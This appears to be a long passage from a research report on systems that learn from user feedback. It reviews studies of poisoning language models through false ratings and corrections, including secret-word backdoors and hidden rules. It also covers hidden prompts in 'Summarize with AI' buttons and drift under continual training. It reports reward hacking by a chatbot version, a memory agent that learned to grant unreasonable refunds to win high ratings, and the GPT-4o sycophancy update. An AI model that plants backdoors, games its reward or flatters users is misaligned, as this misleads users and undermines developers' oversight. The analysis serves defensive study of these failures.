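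Automatic quality estimation, in which a program scores a translation without a reference translation, can also determine the size of the review queue. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) describes how. A company first has people label a representative sample and decides how many faulty segments it can tolerate leaving unchecked. It then finds the score threshold that stays within that limit and counts how many segments would go to review.

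Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sample segments contain an error and the company will accept 30 faulty segments. If it has to send 400 segments to reviewers to catch the other 70, it should plan to review 40% of its output. This plan works only if reviewers fix every error they see, and the translators in Minder and colleagues' study left 37% of errors untouched. At that rate, reviewers would miss about 26 of the 70, leaving 56 faulty segments. Even if they checked all 1,000 segments, 37 would still be faulty, so no threshold could meet the target of 30.

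ModernMT promotes quality estimation as a replacement for random or complete review. In its hypothetical example, an estimator adapted to the customer's data finds 90% of major problems in the lowest-scoring 20% of sentences. The company says early tests suggest similar results. The measured result for Pali was much lower.

Wikipedia instead selects edits for review by who made them, which takes almost no work once the rules are set. A translation company could likewise check only new or occasional contributors. But the German edition's threshold for trusted status is based on activity rather than accuracy, and experienced translators also miss errors and over-correct. Random checks of trusted users' edits would show whether those edits should still go unreviewed.

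### Learning at once for the author, later for everyone else

Review and fast learning conflict less if a correction can take effect in stages. The correction immediately updates the model or memory of the user who made it, but reaches other users only after approval. For example, a translator who changes *dicker Wald* to *dichter Wald* sees the right phrase in the next sentence, while the shared engine stays the same until a reviewer approves the change.

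This shortens the queue because personal preferences don't need review. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study of chat complaints, a language model judged that 47.9% of them should apply to every user who asked the same question. If the same share held for the 10,000 daily edits, 4,790 would need review. That would take 7 people at the assumed rate, or 17 at the Czech reviewers' speed. Grouping identical corrections would save more work, since a reviewer could settle all of the linguist's replacements of *sala virtual* with one decision.

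However, if the program wrongly sorts a real correction as a preference, no reviewer will see it and it won't reach anyone else. Staging also doesn't protect authors from their own mistakes.

An unreviewed correction may also reach people other than its author. memoQ's working memory collects the work of all the translators and reviewers on a project, so a colleague can reuse a wrong segment before anyone has reviewed it. If a reviewer later rejects the segment, the company has to remove it from the working memory and keep it out of the master memory. It should also tell the author about the rejection, which FlaggedRevs does not do on Wikipedia.

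No published study appears to have measured how an approval delay affects an adaptive system. The trials with translators compared engines that learned after every sentence with engines that did not learn. In Domingo and colleagues' trial, a document took about an hour and a half to two hours. If approvals took as long as they do on the German Wikipedia, where the median delay is two hours, at least half would come too late to help with the same document. With the Russian edition's delay, almost all would. Later documents for the same client could still benefit, but nobody knows by how much. Researchers could measure the effect of delay by giving similar groups of translators the same engine and releasing approved corrections to it immediately, after two hours or after two days.

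## Attack experiments: poisoning through user feedback

Poisoning means deliberately supplying false feedback so that a system learns something harmful or untrue. The attacker in this section has an ordinary account and no access to the training data, the model's weights or the company's software. They can send requests and then edit, rate or complain about the answers like any other user, and the system treats their feedback as sincere. If the product learns only from ratings, the attacker can't write the false text and can only approve it after the model produces it.

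### Why a small share can be enough

Suppose a translation engine learns from 100,000 corrections, of which 50 (0.05%) are false. If all 50 concern one rare term, and only five honest corrections concern that term, then 91% (50/55) of the corrections for it are false. The other 99,945 corrections do little to offset the false ones, because a gradient step like the one for *Klingen* mainly affects similar passages.

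The same attack on a common term would probably fail, because if users had also submitted 5,000 honest corrections about it, the 50 false ones would make up only about 1% of the total. Obscure topics are therefore the easiest targets, and the fewest users would notice a mistake in them. In Shivaswamy and Joachims' bound, a steady stream of false corrections counts as slack, which more data does not reduce.

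### False ratings for a language model

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could change a language model using only requests and ratings. They assumed that the developer regularly trains on users' upvotes and downvotes without filtering them. Their simulated attacker made requests that the model answered sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely, and upvoted the false answers. In the standard set-up, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings. The main results are for Zephyr-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, trained with KTO, a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad.

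The table shows how often the model chose or wrote what the attacker wanted.

| Attacker's aim | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in an invented animal, the "wag" | 5% | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | Not given | 53% | 60% |

Each multiple-choice question had two options, so a model that guessed would choose the false one half the time. The 53% for code is therefore weak evidence by itself. The open-ended result is more worrying because 60% of the programs the model wrote switched off the check that a website's security certificate is genuine, which could let someone intercept the data the program sends.

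The model did not mention the invented animal or the false news in open-ended answers, even when as many as 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were false. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were false, false claims appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a tendency the model already has, such as writing code carelessly, than to make it contradict facts it has learned. Their results therefore raise more concern about coding assistants than about chatbots that answer factual questions.

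For the false news, the number of false ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 false ratings mixed into 10,000 honest ones, about 1% of the total, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the false ratings all push in one direction while the honest ones mostly concern other things. The honest ratings came from a general-purpose dataset, so few probably concerned the same headlines. The experiment resembles the attack on a rare term and doesn't show what would happen on a topic that many honest users also rate.

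The poisoning hardly changed the model's general ability. In the test with the invented animal, its score on TinyMMLU, a short exam covering many subjects, stayed at around 60%, so a developer who checked only such scores would have released the poisoned model.

When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. They meant this as an upper limit for an attacker with special access. But a product that trains on edited text gives ordinary users much the same control, because they write the text the model imitates. A false edit may therefore do more damage than a false upvote, although this experiment did not test edits made through a normal product.

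The attack also worked with DPO, but the reported increase on multiple-choice questions was only 11%, and the false claim appeared in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable, which seems to overstate how well the attack worked with DPO. They checked whether GPT-5, a much stronger model, would produce the false answers on request, and it did 43% of the time. They did not train GPT-5 on the ratings, so the attack's effect on a model of that size remains unknown.

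### Earlier attacks by paid annotators

Before researchers studied ordinary users, they studied the people developers pay to compare answers. Developers usually use these comparisons to train a reward model that predicts which answer people prefer, and then train the language model to earn high predicted rewards.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulates a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The annotator's aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour only when the secret word appears. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned (212 of them), the share of cases in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safer answer fell from 73.3% to 42.5% when the secret word was present. Without the word, the share stayed at about 74%.

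The language model was harder to corrupt. The backdoor survived the second stage only when about 5% of the comparisons, more than 2,000, were false. An attack on a single topic, murder, worked at 3%. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker, but warned that automatic training on feedback from millions of untrusted users could make such data even harder to check.

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) planted the same kind of backdoor in models trained with DPO, which has no separate reward model. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Llama 2's answers averaged 3.42 when the attacker mislabeled the most influential 0.5% of the data. With randomly chosen examples, the attacker had to mislabel 4% to reach a similar average (3.43).

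To pick influential examples, the attacker first has to train a model on the clean data, which an ordinary user can't do. The best examples also differed between models, so an attacker can't reliably find them using a public model and then use them against a private one. Without a secret word, the attack needed far more data. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison 25% of the data with chosen examples to match the effect of poisoning 50% at random. It is therefore much harder to damage a model generally than to change it in a narrow way.

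Researchers have reported that the absolute number of poisoned examples also matters in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor regardless of the size of the model or dataset. That number doesn't carry over to ratings, because the attacker publishes documents instead of giving feedback.

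### Spam filters and crowd-sourced translations

The best-documented real attacks are on email filters, which learn from users who mark messages as spam or "not spam". Spammers have a financial reason to mislabel messages. Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* at least four large campaigns against Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers marked huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". He does not report how much spam got through as a result.

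Microsoft sued an alleged spamming operation over a similar scheme in 2010. The company alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate, according to *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010). Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that an associate of the main defendant cited users who had moved the messages out of their junk folders as evidence that the messages weren't spam. Scarrow, a Microsoft manager, wrote that the filter was still blocking spam from the scheme.

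Other spammers used hijacked accounts to vote "not spam". Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found about 1.1 million accounts that criminals had probably taken over for this purpose. The votes let a spammer's computers send mail for longer before the filter blocked them.

Pranksters have also poisoned translations through user feedback. In 2010, Facebook let users propose translations of its system messages and vote on them. Members of a Turkish forum voted together for offensive versions, which the software accepted automatically, according to Softpedia's *Turkish system messages poisoned with bad words* (2010). The Register (2011) reported a similar prank.

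In 2016, Microsoft's Bing translated "Daesh", an Arabic acronym for the group Islamic State, as "Saudi Arabia". According to The Independent's *Microsoft search engine Bing translates Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'*, a Microsoft executive blamed crowd-sourced suggestions, which could take the top place if more than 1,000 people made them. But Digital Journal reported that the cause was uncertain and that the executive was speculating about a deliberate campaign. In both the Facebook and Bing cases, the reported weakness was a vote-counting rule, and there is no evidence that anyone retrained a translation model on the false suggestions.

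### Tay and the cases of 2026

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is often cited as an example of poisoning, but there is little public evidence that it was one. Within hours of its release on Twitter in March 2016, Tay was repeating users' offensive remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a "specific vulnerability" but did not explain what it was, as The Next Web (2016) noted. The users' messages may have changed Tay's weights, entered a memory, or only influenced its replies in the same conversation. In the last case, Tay would not have learned from them.

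No public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to show attackers changing a language model through its rating buttons. This is weak evidence of safety, because companies rarely publish such incidents and a successful narrow attack might go unnoticed.

Attackers have also used routes other than feedback. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described companies that hide instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking a button sends the user's assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. In June, OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) recorded marketers flooding Reddit with promotional posts to influence chatbots' answers. Both cases show that businesses will pay to influence what assistants recommend, so rating buttons would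 be an obvious target if manipulating them worked.

### Limits on scope and on accounts

Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, so the evidence on how to stop false feedback comes from other systems and simple calculations. One defence is to let each correction affect only the person who made it. An attacker who submits 200 false ratings then corrupts only their own assistant, but honest corrections don't help other users either. This defence doesn't protect users if an outsider can write to their account or memory, which the hidden instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons are meant to do.

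The operator of a shared model can instead limit how much each account contributes. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples per user, or reducing their weight as a user submits more. Suppose the 50 false corrections in the rare-term example come from one account and the five honest ones from five different people. If each account counts once per term, the false share falls from 91% to one in six, or 17%. An attacker with 10 accounts can raise it to 67%, and an attacker with 50 can bring it back to 91%.

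Caps therefore raise the price of an attack but don't prevent it, as the millions of accounts alleged in the Hotmail case suggest. Bursztein notes that limits on accounts have helped create a black market in them. Caps also reduce the influence of honest experts. A linguist who replaces *sala virtual* 35 times in a document would count once, the same as someone seeing the term for the first time.

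### Weighting users by their track record

A system can also give less weight to people whose earlier feedback looks wrong. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a program that learns to tell safe from unsafe chat messages. Simulated users labelled its 200 training messages, about ten each. In most tests, half the users were "trolls". Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight" trolls submitted only veiled abuse, such as insults without swear words, and labelled it safe.

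To find suspicious labels, the researchers trained models on part of the data and compared their predictions with the users' labels on the rest. They then removed individual labels that disagreed with the predictions, all the labels of users who disagreed too often, or both. A softer method scored each label as

score = α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other labels)

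and removed labels with low scores. Trust is the probability that the model gives to the user's label. The table shows the trained program's error rate on clean test messages, averaged over several runs.

| Method | Honest users only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
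| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Score label and user together | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove trolls' data with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Judging users and labels together worked best against ordinary trolls, cutting the error rate from 31% to 12%. When all users were honest, most filters raised the error rate by one or two percentage points because they discarded some correct labels.

All the filters in the table made results worse with gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues think this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of veiled abuse. The same problem would arise with the rare term. A model trained on 50 false corrections and five honest ones would learn the false ones, and the filter would then remove the honest ones as suspicious.

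The researchers also studied real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. In a sample of 527 messages, considering a user's other messages helped identify the bad ones. The researchers did not test whether a chatbot learned better without them.

A translator's good record can keep a rare but correct edit from being removed. Suppose that α is 0.5, the system removes any correction that scores below 0.4, and a translator submits one to which the model assigns a low probability, giving it a trust of 0.1. If the translator's other corrections average 0.9, the score is 0.5 and the correction stays. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.15 and the system removes it. The second translator might be a troll or an honest speaker of a regional variety whose usage regularly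 differs from the majority's. Newcomers have no record, and a patient attacker can build a good one by submitting honest corrections first.

### Agreement between unrelated users

Requiring several people to make the same correction stops a lone attacker only if those people act independently. The Turkish forum members were different people following a shared plan, and a single spammer can control hijacked accounts that belong to unrelated people.

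Ramachandran and colleagues looked for groups of accounts with suspicious voting behaviour. They report a false positive rate of 0.17% and nearly ten times the effectiveness of earlier clustering methods designed to find accounts that send spam. If 0.17% is the share of honest accounts that the method flags, a service with 10 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 17,000. Honest users who share an unusual language or interest may be at greater risk of being wrongly flagged, because they could also vote alike.

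A high threshold also excludes corrections that few people can make. Bing's rule required suggestions from more than 1,000 users, which hardly any specialist term would attract but an organised campaign might. A lower threshold helps both specialists and attackers. Even a simple majority rule would have left the error in the medical abstract, because most translators overlooked the missing negation.

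### Tests on known facts

Bursztein recommends testing every new version before release on a "golden" set of curated examples that it must get right. This can catch a broad attack, but the models poisoned by Hillel and colleagues and by Rando and Tramèr passed general tests because the damage was narrow. A test on wags would have revealed the falsehood the model had learned, but nobody has a reason to write one in advance.

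Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, tested such a gate on a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Their system compares the model's answers with reference answers, then edits a file of written instructions rather than the model's weights. It keeps the new version only if it scores higher on a separate set of validation questions. The attacker contributed practice questions with false reference answers. This gives an attacker more control than a rating does, but it resembles submitting a false correction.

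When 30% of the 400 practice questions had false answers, the instructions gained a hidden rule in all three runs, even though the validation questions were clean. The model then gave the attacker's answer to all 200 test questions that contained a secret tag and to none of the 200 without it. In the one run with a direct comparison, it answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly, compared with 171 without poisoning. Deleting the rule from the file stopped the behaviour.

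If a test scores only the whole update, a harmful edit that doesn't affect the score can pass because useful edits in the same update raise the score. Testing edits separately would help, but would take many more tests.

The gate did work in a smaller experiment with 10 false answers among 100 practice questions, where no version with the hidden rule beat the existing instructions. When 5 of the 100 validation answers were also false, a version with the rule passed the gate. Koh and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the results don't establish a safe level of poisoning, but they show why a developer should not build the validation set from the same user feedback that trains the system. The attack also failed in all three runs on a spreadsheet task, where the software tended to make the attacker's exact rule vague or discard it.

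To make tests more specific, a developer can run the old and new models on the same requests, as Bursztein also suggests, and look at where their answers differ. If 55 corrections concern one rare term, the requests should include that term. A person would still have to decide whether the change is right, and human reviewers accept some false corrections. A sudden change can also be legitimate, as when a new name enters the news or a client adopts a new term. A test written for the old answer would then block a valid correction.

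## Long-run experiments: drift when a system keeps learning from users

A system that learns from its users can get worse even when no one is attacking it. Each update changes the outputs that users react to next, so a small mistake in one round can affect what the system learns in every later round. The system can then drift, or gradually move away from the behaviour its developer wanted. The trials with translators and most of the published live tests of products were too short to show much drift.

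### Nightly training for up to a year

In *Learning through Discernment*, Sirisilp Kongsilp let a small language model work by day and trained it each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The study included 127 runs, the longest lasting a simulated year. In 115 of them, the model was Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, and its task was to buy products in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

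The model received 30 requests a day, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 under $60. It searched the shop until it bought something or had taken 15 steps, and a simulated user then reacted in words. Nightly training updated only an adapter and used the 150 most recent examples, so older ones gradually dropped out. A regular test scored the model's purchases from 0 to 100 on 50 requests that were never used in training.

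The first experiment compared different judges over 14 days.

| Who decided what the model learned from | Average exam score on day 14 |
| --- | --- |
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, never misread | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

With the true outcome as judge, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. One run continued for a year and ended at 61. When the model judged itself, it also improved quickly but then lost most of the gain. Kongsilp ran the version that received the user's words five times, for a year each. The average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three runs at 0.

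Changing the adapter's design did not prevent the decline. Kongsilp tried four designs, including one that froze the adapter every two days and added a new one. Their averages ranged from 46 to 53 on day 7 and from 26 to 38 on day 14.

The model learned the simple skill of pressing the "Buy Now" button, but it did not learn to choose better products. Before training, it completed a purchase in 19% of exam tasks, and those purchases scored 67 on average, for an overall score of about 13 (0.19 × 67). After 14 days of training judged by the true outcome, it completed a purchase in 99% of tasks at an average of 63, for an overall score of about 62. The runs that collapsed had mostly stopped buying anything.

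The comparison between judges is also not quite even. Under every judge except the true outcome, the model got a second try after a bad attempt and trained on the pair if the second try succeeded. Some of the difference may come from these extra examples.

### Thanks for a failed attempt

Kongsilp next used a separate model to classify each attempt as a success or failure from the user's reaction. This model stayed fixed and was not shown what the shopping model had bought, so the shopping model could not influence how its work was judged. The first version worked fairly well with users who reacted plainly. Four of its five runs were at 34 to 59 on day 14, although no run had learned from more than seven attempts.

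More realistic users exposed a weakness in the second version. The model bought nothing for the shopper who wanted loafers, but the shopper left with the words "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader gave this reaction 100 out of 100, so the model trained on the failed attempt. Three of the five runs trained on between one and three such reactions on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 the next day, and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

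A single bad lesson can do this much damage because a run had at most six lessons on its first night. The damage then sustains itself because a model that has stopped buying can only produce failures, and each time the reader mistakes thanks for approval, another failed attempt enters the training data. In the three collapsed runs, 96% to 100% of lessons were failures.

The third version of the reader first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, which excludes thanks for the effort, sarcasm, silence and remarks such as "I guess that'll do". It then scores only the clear verdicts. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also recognised fewer real approvals, accepting 59% of plain ones such as "ok, thanks", down from 70%.

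Four of the five runs with this stricter reader scored 53–60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored with the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four later declined too, to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, even though only 2–10% of their lessons were failures.

Kongsilp does not know what causes the fade. Clear approval was rare, so these runs gained about two lessons a day, compared with 20 in the runs judged by the true outcome. At the slower rate, a lesson stayed among the 150 most recent examples for about three weeks instead of two days. Repeated training on the same few purchases could have made the model worse at others, but nobody has tested this. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome runs to two lessons a day to test whether scarcity alone causes the fade.

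### Customers who could not see the result

Shoppers in these experiments always knew whether they had received the right product. In τ²-bench, a test of customer service, simulated customers see only the conversation, so they can't check the database to see whether the agent has really cancelled a flight or exchanged an order.

Kongsilp ran the same nightly training there for 30 days, with models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and three runs per condition. Kongsilp trained the models on airline and retail tasks and also tested them on telecoms tasks, which were never used in training. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed on the first and last day.

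| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecoms | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 | 23 → 13 |
| 1.7B, stricter reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 | 23 → 4 |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 | 21 → 13 |
| 0.6B, stricter reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 | 21 → 15 |

In 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. The reader had understood these customers correctly. One customer who wanted to cancel all upcoming flights thanked the agent warmly at the end, although it had not completed the task. Even a better reader could not have caught this, because the customer didn't know the task was unfinished. A client who orders a translation because they can't read the original may likewise approve a fluent mistranslation.

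Correct lessons caused problems too. When the true outcome was the judge, about three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often, and telecoms scores fell in all six runs. Learning only from successes may therefore narrow a model towards what it already does well. The exams were small, so changes of less than about 10 points could be chance, and there were no runs without training for comparison. The judges differed most clearly in the larger model's airline score, which ended at 35% in every run with the true outcome and averaged 2% in runs with the reader.

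### How much the failed lessons explain

Across 97 shopping runs of 14 days each, runs with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on the final exam (Spearman's ρ = −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Excluding the runs that used the true outcome weakened the correlation to −0.61.

This evidence is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed has only failed attempts to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, since all runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that run never learned from anything.

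These models were very small, and a larger one might judge its own work better or recover from a bad lesson. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones in the shop. The stricter reader also had an advantage in the shop, because the instructions for labelling its training data included an example almost identical to the loafers shopper's farewell. Kongsilp did not design the customers in τ²-bench, and with them the reader's lessons were mostly failures.

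### Other experiments with many rounds

A shorter experiment with real people had better results. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers describe abstract shapes to a model until it selected the right ones. They then had the model review its past conversations and infer from each person's next message whether its choice had been right, and they trained it on the choices that people seemed to accept. Over six rounds in four weeks, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. The original model, retested in the last round, succeeded only 33% of the time, so the improvement did not come from people getting better at the game.

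The crowdworkers knew which shapes were right and could see what the model had selected, so their reactions were informed. Fewer than one in ten of the choices that the model classified as accepted had drawn a negative reaction. The best version also started afresh each round and trained on all the data so far. Two other versions, trained with a different method (KTO), continued from the previous round's weights. One kept improving for the three rounds it ran, while the other got worse and began to write impossible commands such as "Deselect select".

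Even the best version stopped improving for two rounds before it recovered. Chen and colleagues expect that it lost some of its other abilities but did not measure this.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, did check other abilities. A small model, Gemma 4 E4B, worked through 1,800 research tasks and received feedback from a simulated user once per task. It then made seven more attempts at each task in a copy of the original files. A frozen copy of the starting model turned the user's feedback into a marking scheme and scored these attempts. The training signal for each attempt was

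(its score − average score of the seven) / standard deviation of the seven scores

so a marker that is equally generous to every attempt does no harm. The model's score on new research tasks rose from 21.3 to 41.2. In a separate run of 2,000 office tasks, it rose from 40.2 to 46.8. The average score on seven general tests stayed at about 53 after the office tasks and improved slightly after the research tasks.

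The simulated user had a list of criteria for each task and could inspect the finished files, so its feedback was much better informed than a customer's thanks. Tan and colleagues also found that the model still improved when 80% of the feedback was misleading. But that test lasted only 20 training steps, so it doesn't show what such feedback would do over months.

Meta has reported the longest series of updates with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main training signal came from paid annotators who read real users' messages and compared possible answers to them, while users' reactions played a smaller part. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests.

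The exception was version 12. Meta's reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on Meta's internal ones. Engagement among people who used the product then fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had learned to exploit the reward model's errors, a less visible form of reward hacking than Composer's broken tool calls. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign. These tests measured how much people used the product and did not check whether the answers were right.

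An agent can drift without any change to its model's weights. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that stored past cases and their ratings in a memory. It behaved safely until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, and its safety score fell sharply. The timing is weak evidence because this was one run with ten test questions at each check.

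Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models made-up histories of this kind. The average share of harmful responses was zero without any memory and 71.8% with these memories. Telling the models to treat the memories as references instead of rules reduced it to 51.4%.

### Forgetting and its remedies

New training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, even if every correction is right. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Three common remedies are replay, regularisation and freezing the base model.

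Replay means mixing older examples with new ones. Zhou and colleagues used it to preserve performance on ordinary speech when training on corrected dictation. The choice of older examples matters. Kongsilp replayed only the most recent lessons, which came mostly from airline tasks in the customer-service test. Kongsilp has not tried a balanced selection.

Regularisation penalises changes to the weights that mattered for earlier work. In a common form, training minimises

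error on new examples + λ × sum over all weights of [importance × (new weight − old weight)²]

where importance is an estimate of how much the earlier work depended on that weight. A large λ protects old abilities but makes new corrections harder to learn.

The third remedy is to freeze the base model and train an adapter. A popular kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two narrow tables. If the narrow tables have a width of 8, the developer trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million for a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights. Earlier research that Kongsilp cites found that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but forgets less.

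Carrión and Casacuberta (2025), in *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Machine Translation*, combine two of these ideas by designing a penalty for LoRA's narrow tables. They report that the penalty preserves earlier knowledge while the engine learns new tasks. They also mix several adapters in proportions the user can adjust, so a translator can change the subject or style without retraining.

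Freezing the base model does not protect people who use the adapter. All of Kongsilp's runs had a frozen base, including those that ended at zero.

Forgetting can be hard to notice. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) describes speech recognisers that researchers trained on Chinese dialects. Errors on standard Mandarin first rose sharply, then fell and seemed to level off. When the researchers prevented most of the early damage, Mandarin errors still rose slowly as training went on, so the apparent plateau had been a mixture of recovery and continued forgetting.

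A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a series of weight updates to a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised its score on easy science questions by 2.0 points but lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, by 6.8. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), a model repeatedly trained itself to absorb new texts. Between the second and fourth rounds of one version, the number of different outputs out of 100 fell from 82 to 5. Accuracy rose slightly, from 35.4% to 36.5%, so a test of accuracy alone would not have shown the loss of variety. Neither experiment used feedback from users, but a developer who updates a model on corrections would face the same problem.

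Small changes are hard to distinguish from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model whose rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning. With 1,000 test answers before and 1,000 after, that is a rise from 4 bad answers to 9, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 each time, it is a rise from 40 to 90, which almost certainly isn't.

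Comparing new versions with a fixed older one matters more when updates are frequent. Suppose each update lowers quality by 0.1 points and the developer's test can't detect a loss smaller than 1 point. Every version would pass a comparison with the one before it, but after 50 updates the system would be 5 points worse. A comparison with a fixed older version would reveal the loss after about ten updates, when a rollback would undo far fewer of them.

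### Post-edited text as training data

Even a flawless post-edit differs from a translation that someone wrote without a machine's draft. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared the two kinds of text in news and subtitles, using three datasets and five translation directions. One measure was variety of vocabulary:

type-token ratio = number of different words / total number of words

It was lower for the post-edits in all six comparisons, by 1.2% to 4.8%, and lower still for the raw machine translations, by 2.9% to 10.9%. Engines tend to produce the most common translation of a word, and post-editors replace only some of these words.

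Toral also measured how closely the grammar followed the source language. After replacing every word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, he calculated

perplexity under a model of the source language − perplexity under a model of the target language

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower perplexity means the word order looks more like the source language's. Perplexity was 2.0% to 13.8% lower for post-edits than for translations from scratch.

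Some of the comparisons are imperfect. In one dataset, the translators working from scratch used a Czech original, while the engines worked from other languages. In another, the translators working from scratch were volunteers and the post-editors were professionals. The engines also date from before 2019. Less variety is sometimes desirable, since a technical manual should use the same term throughout, but Toral's data contained no technical texts.

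Toral warned that heavy use of post-editing could make the target language poorer over time. He did not retrain an engine on post-edits, so his study doesn't show that the effect compounds. Kongsilp cites research that found models get worse when they train on their own outputs for several generations. But post-edits are different because a person has restored some of the variety.

A rough calculation suggests how far the effect could go. In Toral's English–German subtitles, the machine's vocabulary was 10.9% less varied than the human translators', and the post-edits' was 3.9% less varied, so about 35% of the gap remained after editing. Suppose that an engine always loses 10.9% relative to the text it learns from, and that each new version learns only from post-edits of the previous one. The gap would then follow

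next gap = 10.9% + 0.35 × current gap

It would grow from 10.9% to 14.8% after one retraining and level off at about 17%. With lighter editing that left 70% of the gap, it would level off at about 36%. Replay would help here too. If half of the training text were translations written from scratch, the limit with the original amount of editing would fall from 17% to about 13%.

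## Incidents and experiments: when learning from users produces sycophancy

People often like to hear that they are right, so a system that learns from their approval can learn to agree with or please them even when that makes it less accurate or useful. This is called sycophantic adaptation. The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update

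OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested the April update. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

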